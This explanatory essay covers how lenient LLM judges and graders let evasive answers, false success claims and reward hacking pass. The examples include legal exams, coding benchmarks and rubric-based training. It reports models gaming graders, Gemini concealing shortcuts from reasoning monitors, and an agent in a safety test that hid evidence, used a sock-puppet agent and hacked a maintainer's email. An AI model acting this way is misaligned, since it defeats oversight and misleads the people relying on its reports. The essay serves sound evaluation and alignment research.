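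Bielik, a Polish open-source model, wrote the exam paper that comes closest to an evasion. According to the examiners, it cited legal provisions already in the exam's case description and copied some of the facts, without interpreting the law. It stayed on the subject by repeating the question. The examiners gave it 5 points out of 90 for substance, and GPT-4o gave it 77.

The examiners knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher, though they denied this. Bias against AI seems unlikely to explain a 77-point difference in one paper's total. The examiners also admitted that the papers had looked convincing at first. One said that GPT-4.1's paper "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

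The form of the task may explain why GPT-4o was strict in one study and lenient in the other. In the Korean study, it compared a short answer with a short official reply and returned a 1 or a 0. Its instructions required the answer to be correct and sufficiently comprehensive. In the Polish study, it awarded points for eight qualities of a long document, and a well-written document can get points for most of them without solving the case. But the studies also differed in language, difficulty and the quality of the answers. A better test would have GPT-4o mark the Polish papers twice, once with points and once as pass or fail on whether they applied the right law.

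### Favouritism towards a judge's own family

Australia's Speakers usually belong to the governing party, and an LLM judge can have a similar tie if its maker also built the system it is judging. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite earlier research that found LLM judges favour their own outputs, and they suspect a similar bias in their results.

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient of the ten models, and all the answers it judged came from another Gemini model. It gave only a tenth of the verdicts but made about 208 of the experiment's 862 wrong acceptances, nearly a quarter. On the 47 most disputed questions, it was right just 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

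This would fit either favouritism towards related models or leniency towards all models. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need to have Gemini judge answers from other companies' models too. If it were equally lenient with those, favouritism wouldn't be the cause.

GPT-4o's marks give little support to the idea that judges favour models from their own maker. In the Polish exam, it ranked Claude's paper above the one by GPT-4.1, also an OpenAI model, while the examiners ranked them the other way round. It also inflated GPT-4.1's mark the least, scoring it 51 points above the examiners' mark, compared with 60 for Claude and 77 for Bielik. However, three papers are too few to settle the question, and the weakest one had the most room for inflation.

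The Korean study is more informative because the answers in its human check were GPT-4o's own. GPT-4o graded them more strictly than people did. In a separate test, GPT-4o chose between an AI-written answer and the agency's official one. When the answering models had all the relevant legal texts, it chose its own answer 17.5% of the time and that of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller Chinese model, 17.4% of the time. Yet when it graded the answers for correctness, it passed 59% of its own and 18% of Qwen's. If GPT-4o favoured its own answers, it would probably not have chosen them over the official ones at almost the same rate as Qwen's.

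So favouritism may depend on the judge and the task. If two judges are otherwise equally good, the one from a different company than the model being scored is still the safer choice, since it has little downside and removes one possible source of leniency. Other sources would remain, as GPT-4o is from a different model family than Bielik and still gave it 85 out of 100.

### When the examiners disagree

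Calling a judge too lenient assumes that we know the right verdict, but experts sometimes disagree about it. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, asked three qualified examiners and 26 language models to mark the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Each had the question, the official marking rules and a reference answer.

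Part of one question was whether a company could demand payment from another company for a refrigerator. One answer correctly concluded that it could, but relied on a general rule about changes of directors and never cited the exception for people who act in good faith, which was the decisive provision in the reference answer.

The examiners gave this answer 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. Under the marking rules, a correct conclusion earns up to 1 point if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good. The rules don't specify which applies when the decisive provision is missing. Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5.

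All three models named the missing provision in their explanations, so their marks were like those of a lenient Speaker who notices an evasion and tolerates it, rather than those of a hurried rater who misses it. Pointing out the omission wouldn't change the marks, because the models had already taken it into account.

Their marks are also close to the examiners' average of 5.3, though no examiner gave a mark near that. A developer who compared the models with the average would find excellent agreement on this answer and miss that one examiner thought it nearly worthless and two thought it good.

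The same split appeared on two other answers to this question. The strict examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5, in or near the lenient examiners' range. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came close to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.3, though it gave one of the answers 5.5. The other three models fell in between. The lenient group included large and small models, cheap and expensive, from many companies.

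This is weak evidence that LLM judges tend to be lenient when the rules allow it, because it comes from three answers to one question and from one strict examiner whose view other examiners might not share. On the remaining 12 answers, the examiners agreed with each other nearly as well as the three leading models did.

Developers tend to choose as a judge the model that agrees best with a panel of experts, which would make the leniency worse here. Two of the three experts were lenient, so a model that marked like the strict one would not be chosen. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also found that legal skill did not predict strictness. Eight of the models had also been tested on the exam. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 20 out of 30 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8, yet they gave the three disputed answers almost equally generous marks, averaging 6 and 6.5.

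A developer who agrees with the strict examiner would have to write that view into the marking rules, for example by capping an answer at 1 point if it leaves out the decisive provision. The experiment with long prompts suggests that most models would then become stricter, but that some would fail good answers. A candidate who explained the good-faith exception correctly but forgot its section number might get 1 out of 10.

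## Agents that pass the tests without doing the task

The judge of an agent's work usually sees only part of it, because the work is spread over the files the agent changed, the programs it ran and any messages or payments it sent. An examiner, by contrast, can see all of a student's work by reading the exam paper carefully.

### What the judge sees

Suppose the shop owner's agent has finished with the checkout page. A judge might look at its final report, the log of its actions, the changed files or the results of a test suite. These can all look fine while the page still charges customers twice. The agent may report that the fix works without having tried a purchase. The log may show an hour of activity that never touched the fault, and the changed files may contain tidy code that solves some other problem. The test suite can pass if none of its tests includes a purchase.

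Benchmarks differ in how much information they give the judge. In *MCP-Bench* (2025), which tests agents that use software tools, the LLM judge receives the agent's final solution, a summary of its actions and a list of the available tools. The judge also receives a precise version of the task, while the agent receives only a vague one. The precise version helps the judge notice a missing result, but the summary of actions can omit a crucial step.

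*AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that can use tools to inspect the environment in which the agent worked. Such a judge could buy something from a test copy of the shop and count the charges. It can therefore treat the agent's report as a claim and check it against the work. This is an advantage over parliament, where the Speaker cannot visit the ambulance station during question time.

### Tests passed and changes merged

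Coding is the best place to study the difference because software projects already have human judges, the maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to merge into the official code.

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard coding benchmark, has 500 tasks taken from real projects. As Epoch AI describes it, the model receives a description of a problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. According to OpenAI, which created the Verified version, one set of tests then checks that the patch solves the problem, and a second set checks that it hasn't broken anything else.

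Passing both sets of tests is much easier than satisfying a maintainer. In a March 2026 review, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects examined 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what wrote them. They would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their inconsistency.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. The adjustment divides the maintainers' acceptance rate for a model's patches by that 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers than under the tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

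The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests had missed. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Only the first group resembles evasion. If a patch fixes a shop owner's checkout page, the owner has what they asked for, even if the next programmer dislikes the code.

The review also gave the agents only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. The newest model dated from late 2025, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. But a gap remains in other kinds of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

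Some incorrect patches passed SWE-bench Verified because the program that read the test logs couldn't handle tests whose output ran over several lines. A repaired version exposed 79 incorrect patches that the original had recorded as passing. Better tests would not have prevented these errors.

### Correct patches that fail the tests

Test suites can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly because the original benchmark's tests were often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the problem. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 27.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks still had tests that rejected correct solutions.

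The 59.4% is about 82 of 138 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had been confident that only 5–10% of tasks were flawed in any way, which now looks too low. But the 59.4% isn't representative of the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined tasks that models had failed, and bad tests are one reason models fail.

The maintainers found much less of this problem in their review. Among patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only one of 27 tasks. Both findings can be true, because a test that requires a particular function name would reject many correct solutions but does no harm if the submitted patches are wrong anyway. As models improve, more of their patches are correct and such tests wrongly reject more of them.

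Even so, Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which leaves only about 30 failed tasks. Mythos must therefore have passed at least 50 of the 82 tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. It may have guessed the project's conventions well. But OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, so a model may pass an overly strict test because it remembers the original fix. On those tasks, a high score may partly measure how closely a patch resembles the human one.

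OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later audited that one too and found similar faults. It explained that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so those tests are a poor general standard for judging other people's solutions.

### How FrontierCode grades a change

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a change. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. They cite experiments by METR, an AI evaluation group, in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote patches that maintainers wouldn't accept.

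More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. Every task has a list of criteria, and the maintainer marks some as blockers, meaning that failing them would stop a merge. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

The benchmark runs ordinary tests and also checks that the change builds, follows the project's style rules and leaves unrelated files alone. An LLM judge assesses qualities such as readability. Two of the other checks address problems that have already come up.

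In one check, the benchmark takes the tests that agents write for their own work and runs them on the original, faulty code, where they have to fail. If the shop's agent wrote a test that passed both before and after its fix, the test wouldn't show whether the double charging had stopped. The check is imperfect, because a test that merely calls a newly added function will also fail on the old code.

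The other concerns tests that are too strict. An LLM adjusts the benchmark's tests to fit the names and wording in the agent's solution, and then runs them as usual. This should keep many correct solutions from failing, but it brings back some of the risk of a lenient judge, because an LLM that adjusts a test too freely could remove the check the test was meant to make.

Task authors also have to test their own criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and by writing a valid solution that differs from the expected one to see whether it fails. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly accepts solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro does.

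A blocker can still be debatable. One task asked for a new function that prints warnings, and for every warning in the code to use it. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. Users would see the same text either way. The maintainer made this a blocker because a later change to the function could send the two parts of the warning to different places. The objection is sensible, but the change scores zero, the same as one that does nothing.

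Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps this method but has 43% more blockers and larger tasks. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which Cognition defines as doing what the request implies but doesn't state. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. An agent that stops a shop from double-charging credit cards but not gift cards is like the Australian ministers who answer only one part of a question.

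| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The weaker models lost far more points than the stronger ones, so the stricter judge separated models that had looked similar. The stricter criteria may not fully explain this, because the new solutions also involve 67% more files on average. These scores date from October 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic says sets a new standard in coding (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

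Some changes that score zero would work for the user, and some that pass lose points over style, so the score does not show that Opus 5.5 fails more than half of what users ask. The standard may also be higher than the one maintainers usually apply. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because closer review found cases that the merged change mishandled. Lu and colleagues give no score for human programmers, but maintainers turned down a third of the patches their own projects had merged, which suggests that the human score would be well below 100%.

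### Judging tool use without an answer key

Much agent work has no test suite. For example, an agent told to refund everyone a shop has charged twice would look up the payments, issue the refunds and email the customers. An LLM judge would often have to decide from the list of actions whether the agent had done this correctly.

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, tested six LLM judges on 3,808 invented office tasks of this sort. Five models planned which tools to use. The judges marked each plan on whether it used the right tools, gave them the right kinds of input, put them in the right order and covered the whole request. Each mark was 0, 0.5 or 1. A simple program that knew the correct plan marked the same four things, and a judge's agreement with the program was

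100% × (1 − average difference between their marks).

Verma and colleagues found that on the hard tasks, where the request was vague, average agreement levelled off at 77–82% for all six judges when they couldn't see the correct plan. Small and large judges did about equally well. One judge's agreement ranged from 69% on the weakest model's plans to 85% on those of a much stronger model, so agreement depended more on which model wrote the plans than on which judge marked them.

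Verma and colleagues attribute the ceiling mainly to the difficulty of the tasks, but leniency could produce much the same pattern. They instructed judges without the correct plan to start from full marks. If a judge gives every plan full marks, its agreement under their formula equals the average mark the plans deserve. Agreement would then be 70% for plans that deserve 70% and 85% for plans that deserve 85%, whichever judge reads them. The six judges did give very similar marks, matching each other 93% of the time without the correct plan and 79% with it.

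When the judges started from half marks instead, agreement rose by 5.6 points for the weakest model's plans and 4.1 for the next weakest, so they had been giving credit to a lot of bad work. For the three stronger models, agreement rose by at most one point. Difficulty is therefore a better explanation for the strong models than for the weak ones.

Showing judges the correct plan helped some and hurt others. Agreement fell by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 for GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues think these two relied too heavily on the order of steps in the reference and marked down plans that ordered the steps differently but would have worked equally well.

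To test this, they gave judges a correct plan for a different task. On hard tasks, Gemini's agreement was 78.9% with the right plan, 78.9% with the wrong one and 84.6% with none. They interpret this as Gemini adhering to whatever reference it is given. But if Gemini had been comparing each plan with the reference, an irrelevant reference should have sharply lowered its agreement. It seems more likely that having any reference changed how it marked. The study's main results also give 82.2% for Gemini with the right plan on what seem to be the same tasks, which makes the exact match between the two 78.9% figures less convincing.

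For one pairing of judge and model, a rubric with a separate instruction for each of the four marks raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt when the judge could see the correct plan. For a second pairing, the rubric raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but the free-form prompt did slightly better on hard tasks. A rubric is worth trying, but developers should test it on their own hardest cases. Letting one judge reason before marking changed its agreement by no more than 0.3 points.

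All of these figures measure agreement with a program, which also makes mistakes. One person checked its marks on 120 hard tasks and agreed with 92.7% of them. The person agreed with only 82.5% of the marks for tool inputs, because the program penalised harmless extras that the person accepted.

### More marks for silence than for a mistake

The same program also gives credit for doing nothing. Verma and colleagues' formulas give full marks for inputs to an agent that uses no tools, since it hasn't given any tool the wrong input. For a task that needs three tools, the formulas produce these marks:

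| What the agent does | Tools | Inputs | Order | Coverage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Uses one wrong tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Uses the right tools but leaves out a necessary input each time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |

An agent that does nothing scores higher (25%) than one that tries but picks the wrong tool (0%). The agent in the last row also scores well, although possibly none of its three steps would run. For example, if it left out the amount each time it tried to issue a refund, the customers would not get their money.

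This rule probably had little effect on the study, which was about the judges. It would matter more to a developer who used the formulas to rank or train agents. Anyone can easily check for this kind of fault by scoring an empty answer, a copy of the request and a polite paragraph that promises nothing, since none of these does any of the task and none should earn credit.

### Scoring a declared failure

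An agent may also say that it could not reproduce the double charge and has changed nothing. FrontierCode's published method gives no credit for this honest admission. An agent that admits its change doesn't work scores zero, the same as one caught falsely claiming success. Since the judge sometimes misses a false claim, an agent can expect a higher score from bluffing than from honesty on any task it can't do.

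The obvious remedy is to give an agent partial credit for declaring that it failed. In the earlier payoff model, an accepted output earned 10 and real work subtracted 3. The credit has to be more than bluffing earns, or the agent will bluff. It also has to be less than the net payoff from real work, or the agent will declare failure on tasks it could have done.

Under the discriminating judge, bluffing earned 5 and real work earned 6.5, so the credit D could be set at 6, which would stop the bluffing without stopping the work. Under the lenient judge, bluffing earned 7.5 and real work earned 6.5, so any D large enough to stop the bluffing would also stop the work.

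A penalty for false claims of success can give an agent a reason to declare failure. Suppose the agent loses 20 points whenever it claims success and the judge rejects the output, but loses nothing when it declares failure.

| Judge | Bluffing earns | Real work earns | Credit that works (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2.5 | 5.5 | Between 2.5 and 5.5 |
| Discriminating | −5 | 5.5 | Between −5 and 5.5 |
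| Harsh | −14 | −11 | Between −14 and −11 |

With the penalty, honesty can score higher than bluffing even under the lenient judge, because that judge rejects bluffs five times as often as real work. Under the discriminating judge, a declared failure could still score zero. But under the harsh judge, which rejects most real work, an agent that could declare failure without losing points would never attempt a task. A developer should therefore measure how often the judge rejects good work before introducing penalties.

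The numbers are invented, and the right credit also depends on how much the user loses from a false claim. The user loses very little if the claim is about a misplaced comma, but if the shop keeps charging its customers twice for another week, the loss may be far greater than the value of the fix.

The judge can discourage agents from giving up immediately by checking part of the declaration against the work. If the agent says it changed nothing, the files should be unchanged, and if it says it tried to reproduce the fault, the log should contain the attempt. A person or another agent will need to retry some of the failed tasks. The judge shouldn't reward an agent for saying a task can't be done when there is a known solution, though the agent may be telling the truth if it says only that it couldn't do the task itself.

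Developers can also include some impossible tasks, such as fixing a fault in a file that doesn't exist. An agent that reports failure on these tasks and gives the right reason should get full marks, since any claim of success must be false.

Partly finished work needs the same treatment. An agent that reports "Credit cards now work, but I haven't fixed gift cards" should score higher than one that submits the same patch and says everything works. The judge can mark each part of the request separately and withhold the partial credit if the agent hides what is missing.

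Finally, a benchmark should report declared failures separately, because a single score doesn't distinguish them from false claims of success. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and complete 45. Of the remaining 55, the first agent declares failure on 40 and wrongly claims success on 15, while the second wrongly claims success on all 55. They have the same success rate, but the first agent's user has 60 claimed successes to check, a quarter of them false, while the second agent's user has 100 to check, more than half of them false.

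## Training a model against a lenient grader

Developers also use judges' verdicts to train models, so a judge's leniency affects what the next version of the model writes as well as the score it gets.

### Ten rounds of selection

Suppose a developer gives a model a large batch of tasks, has a judge accept or reject each output, trains the model to imitate the accepted ones, and repeats the process with the new version. At the start, 30% of the outputs are evasive, like the report on the checkout page that describes better logging but leaves out whether customers will still be charged twice. The judge accepts 75% of the evasions but only 60% of the real attempts, because real attempts at hard tasks sometimes fail visibly, for example by leaving a page that no longer loads.

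Out of 1,000 outputs, the judge accepts 225 of the 300 evasions and 420 of the 700 real attempts. Evasions were 30% of what the model wrote, but they make up 35% of what it now learns from. Each round multiplies the odds of evasion (the number of evasions per real attempt) by 0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 1.25. After n rounds,

odds of evasion = (0.30 ÷ 0.70) × 1.25ⁿ.

The table compares this judge with a stricter one that accepts only 50% of evasions and the same 60% of real attempts.

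| Rounds of training | Evasive outputs, lenient judge | Pass rate, lenient judge | Evasive outputs, stricter judge | Pass rate, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 64.5% | 30% | 57.0% |
| 1 | 35% | 65.2% | 26% | 57.4% |
| 5 | 57% | 68.5% | 15% | 58.5% |
| 10 | 80% | 72.0% | 6% | 59.4% |

A developer who saw only the pass rates would prefer the lenient judge, even though training against it ruined the model. The lenient judge's pass rate rises by 7.5 points, compared with 2.4 for the stricter judge.

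The model doesn't need to intend any of this, only to copy what the judge accepted. Evasion spreads here because it passes more often than real answers do, even if real answers don't have the drawback they had in the earlier payoff model.

Making the judge stricter on all outputs wouldn't help, because only the ratio of the two pass rates matters. A judge that halved both rates would leave the ratio at 1.25. A judge that cut both by 20 points, to 55% and 40%, would raise it to 1.375, and 91% of outputs would be evasive after ten rounds.

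The example assumes that every output is either evasive or a real attempt, that the model reproduces the accepted mixture exactly, and that the pass rates never change. The last assumption matters most, because a model that trains on successful attempts should get better at the task. If the pass rate for real attempts rose by three percentage points a round, evasions would peak at 45% of outputs and fall to 36% by the tenth round. But evasions can also become more convincing, as the wrong answers did in Wen and colleagues' study.

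Most developers also use more elaborate methods than copying accepted outputs. One of them, GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely. An evasion that outscores real attempts at the same task therefore still becomes more common.

### How a reward model learns to be lenient

A reward model usually calculates the chance that raters will choose output A over output B from the scores it gives them:

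1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

Suppose raters comparing a fluent evasion with an honest but visibly flawed attempt choose the evasion 70% of the time, because many of them don't notice that it dodges the question. A reward model fitted to those choices would score the evasion about 0.85 higher. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it, because most raters make the same mistake. Testing the model's predictions against the raters' choices wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because the model predicts those choices correctly.

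Reward models also make their own mistakes, which training can exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happened as they trained a language model harder to score highly. The experiment would have needed a huge number of human ratings, so they used a "gold" reward model instead and trained other reward models on its choices. As they optimised the language model against these reward models, the score they gave it kept rising, but its gold score rose at first and then fell.

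The same thing happened when they left the language model alone, generated n answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest learned score. In that case the gold score followed a simple curve:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d).

Here d measures how far the outputs have moved from what the model would normally write, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. A developer who watches only the learned score will pass both points without noticing.

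Those models are long out of date, and the experiment used simulated people. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that don't use a reward model.

### Rubrics as rewards

For open-ended tasks, many developers now use an LLM judge with a rubric instead of a reward model. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The rubric makes the standard visible, but the model being trained can still learn to raise its score without doing what the score is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

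Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced reward hacking. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions and on following instructions, and added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. In six of the eight combinations of task and feature, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell.

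Training with the bonus for self-praise could make a model much worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training with the ordinary judge raised the score to 47.4, while training with the bonus lowered it to 36.1.

In the other two combinations, the model never exploited the bonus, perhaps because the rewarded feature was too rare in its answers for training to reinforce. Features that already tended to accompany good answers spread soonest. In the instruction-following task, certain words that were about equally common in successful and unsuccessful answers took hold by step 116 of training. Self-praise took until step 478, and its odds were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. Nearly all good answers stay on the subject, so a judge that gives too much credit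 for staying on the subject would probably harm the model early in training.

### What a lenient judge rewards

A planted bonus is cruder than the faults of real judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak judge with a strong one, without altering either. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions and used a panel of three leading models as the reference. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of the criteria in each subject.

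Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues counted how many of the training judge's newly credited criteria were rejected by all three panel members. Under the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards. A developer who tested GPT-4o-mini before training would have found it a tolerable judge, but by the end most of its new credits were wrong. The true shares may be higher, because criteria rejected by only one or two panel members weren't counted as wrongly credited.

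The model trained with the weak judge also did worse on HealthBench. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, the score was still improving at the end.

The wrong credits resemble the rulings of Australian Speakers. Of 53,447 wrong credits, 33% went to answers that met only part of a criterion, and 21% went to answers that were merely on the right topic. Yet the judges had a strict instruction for criteria with several parts: "Only return true if all of the criteria are met." The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. So the strict rule didn't prevent the mistakes with either judge, although the strong judge followed it much more faithfully.

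### A strict judge with an incomplete rubric

Even the strong judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged the same answers as a whole, without the rubrics. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about one point more complete, but 2.9 points less concise, 1.1 points less relevant and nearly a point less accurate.

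Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the result to the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to rewarding an answer for containing something and only 9% to penalising errors or unwanted material. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should include, but they can't list every false or irrelevant sentence it might add. Training therefore produced longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones.

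A rubric can reward evasion in the same way. Suppose the rubric for the ambulance question gives equal weight to naming the region, the night, the reasons and the number out of service. A reply that covers everything except the number scores 75%, though the number is the only thing the member asked for. If the rubric made the number a blocker, as FrontierCode does with criteria that would stop a merge, the reply would score zero.

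No people rated the whole answers, so the result depends on trusting the panel to judge them without a rubric. The result is still fairly credible, because LLM judges are known to favour long answers and here they preferred the shorter ones. HealthBench doesn't contradict this, because it too is a rubric. About three-quarters of its weight is on things an answer should contain, so a rising score could reflect the same padding.

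Training still did much less damage with the strong judge than with the weak one. It lowered the overall quality of medical answers by 2.26 points on the seven-point scale with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so luck may account for part of the difference, but the drop was smaller with the strong judge in both subjects.

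### Checking with a second judge

A developer can't always afford to train with the best judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to score every answer during training. Every 20 steps, they checked the model with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per word. Both judges graded the same answers to questions from outside the training set.

On medical questions, the training judge's and the stronger judge's scores rose together until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. By step 600, the stronger judge's score in science had fallen more than 21 points from its peak.

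The size of the gap between the two judges' scores is weak evidence of hacking, since one judge may simply be stricter. A constant difference in strictness would lower that judge's scores throughout training, but it wouldn't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rose, so this divergence is better evidence of hacking. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence would still be inconclusive if the stronger judge's own errors changed during training.

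They tried to prevent the decline by removing a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. Generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts, so a model that learns to open every answer with a tidy summary can earn credit on all of those prompts. Random removal means the model can no longer count on that credit. The method works less well when criteria nearly duplicate each other. If three criteria all reward tidy summaries and each is dropped independently with a probability of 50%, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a group raises this to 50%.

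For the largest model, removing half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. But ordinary training had reached 67.5% in science near step 200. A developer who used the stronger judge's scores to decide when to stop would have gained far more than one who removed criteria and trained to the end. Doing both produced the highest peak, 69.8%.

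Those peaks are slightly inflated, because each is the best of about 30 checks. Picking the version that a judge scores highest is also a mild form of the best-of-n selection that Gao and colleagues studied. A developer who did this hundreds of times would eventually select for the second judge's mistakes as well, and would need a third judge to get a fair score.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. While that likelihood was rising, the model was still learning what the rubric asked for. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of training. The measure could help a developer decide when to stop training, but it wouldn't reveal anything missing from the rubric.

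Another option is to fix the criteria before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) does this, and criticises methods that act during training for leaving the rubric's faults in place. In the ambulance example, the criterion "discusses ambulance availability" rewards the minister's evasion, so it might be replaced with "states how many ambulances were out of service last Friday night, or says that the figure is unavailable".

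### Google's accidental penalty

Strict grading can also backfire if it covers what a model says about its work. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning.

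Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the model used 61% fewer words associated with hacking in its reasoning over the course of training, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

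These percentages are shares of the shortcuts, not of all outputs. If the 26% is a fair guide to how many shortcuts the model took, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 at the end. The shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. A developer who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

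A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it. If it gives up the shortcut, it also loses any reward the shortcut was earning, so training favours not mentioning it. The odds of a shortcut going unmentioned rose by a factor of about 4.5. In the ten-round example, unmentioned shortcuts would only have to pass 16% more often than mentioned ones to produce that change, such as 93% of the time against 80%.

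A Speaker who rebuked ministers for saying "I won't answer that" but let evasions pass would have the same effect on open refusals.

Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, since ordinary training may have rewarded those anyway. The run was also small and was not used in any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

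Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer can still penalise the shortcut itself when a test or a reader finds it in the code. But reasoning that isn't penalised can still be incomplete. Even at the start of Google's run, someone who relied on the reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine.

### How far better grading can go

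Researchers disagree about whether better judges can contain reward hacking as models become more capable. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings and recently joined OpenAI's board, is among the most worried. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The argument starts from the difference between compliance and responsiveness. Training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping, and more capable models are learning to game the grading.

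Christiano's example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent had posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge, and the software's maintainer was blocking it. The agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user to support the request, and hacked the maintainer's email. This is far more serious than an evasive report because the agent deceived and attacked the person judging its work. But it is one case from a test, and Field's account doesn't establish that training on scores caused the agent's behavior.

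In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. In the same interview, he put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%.

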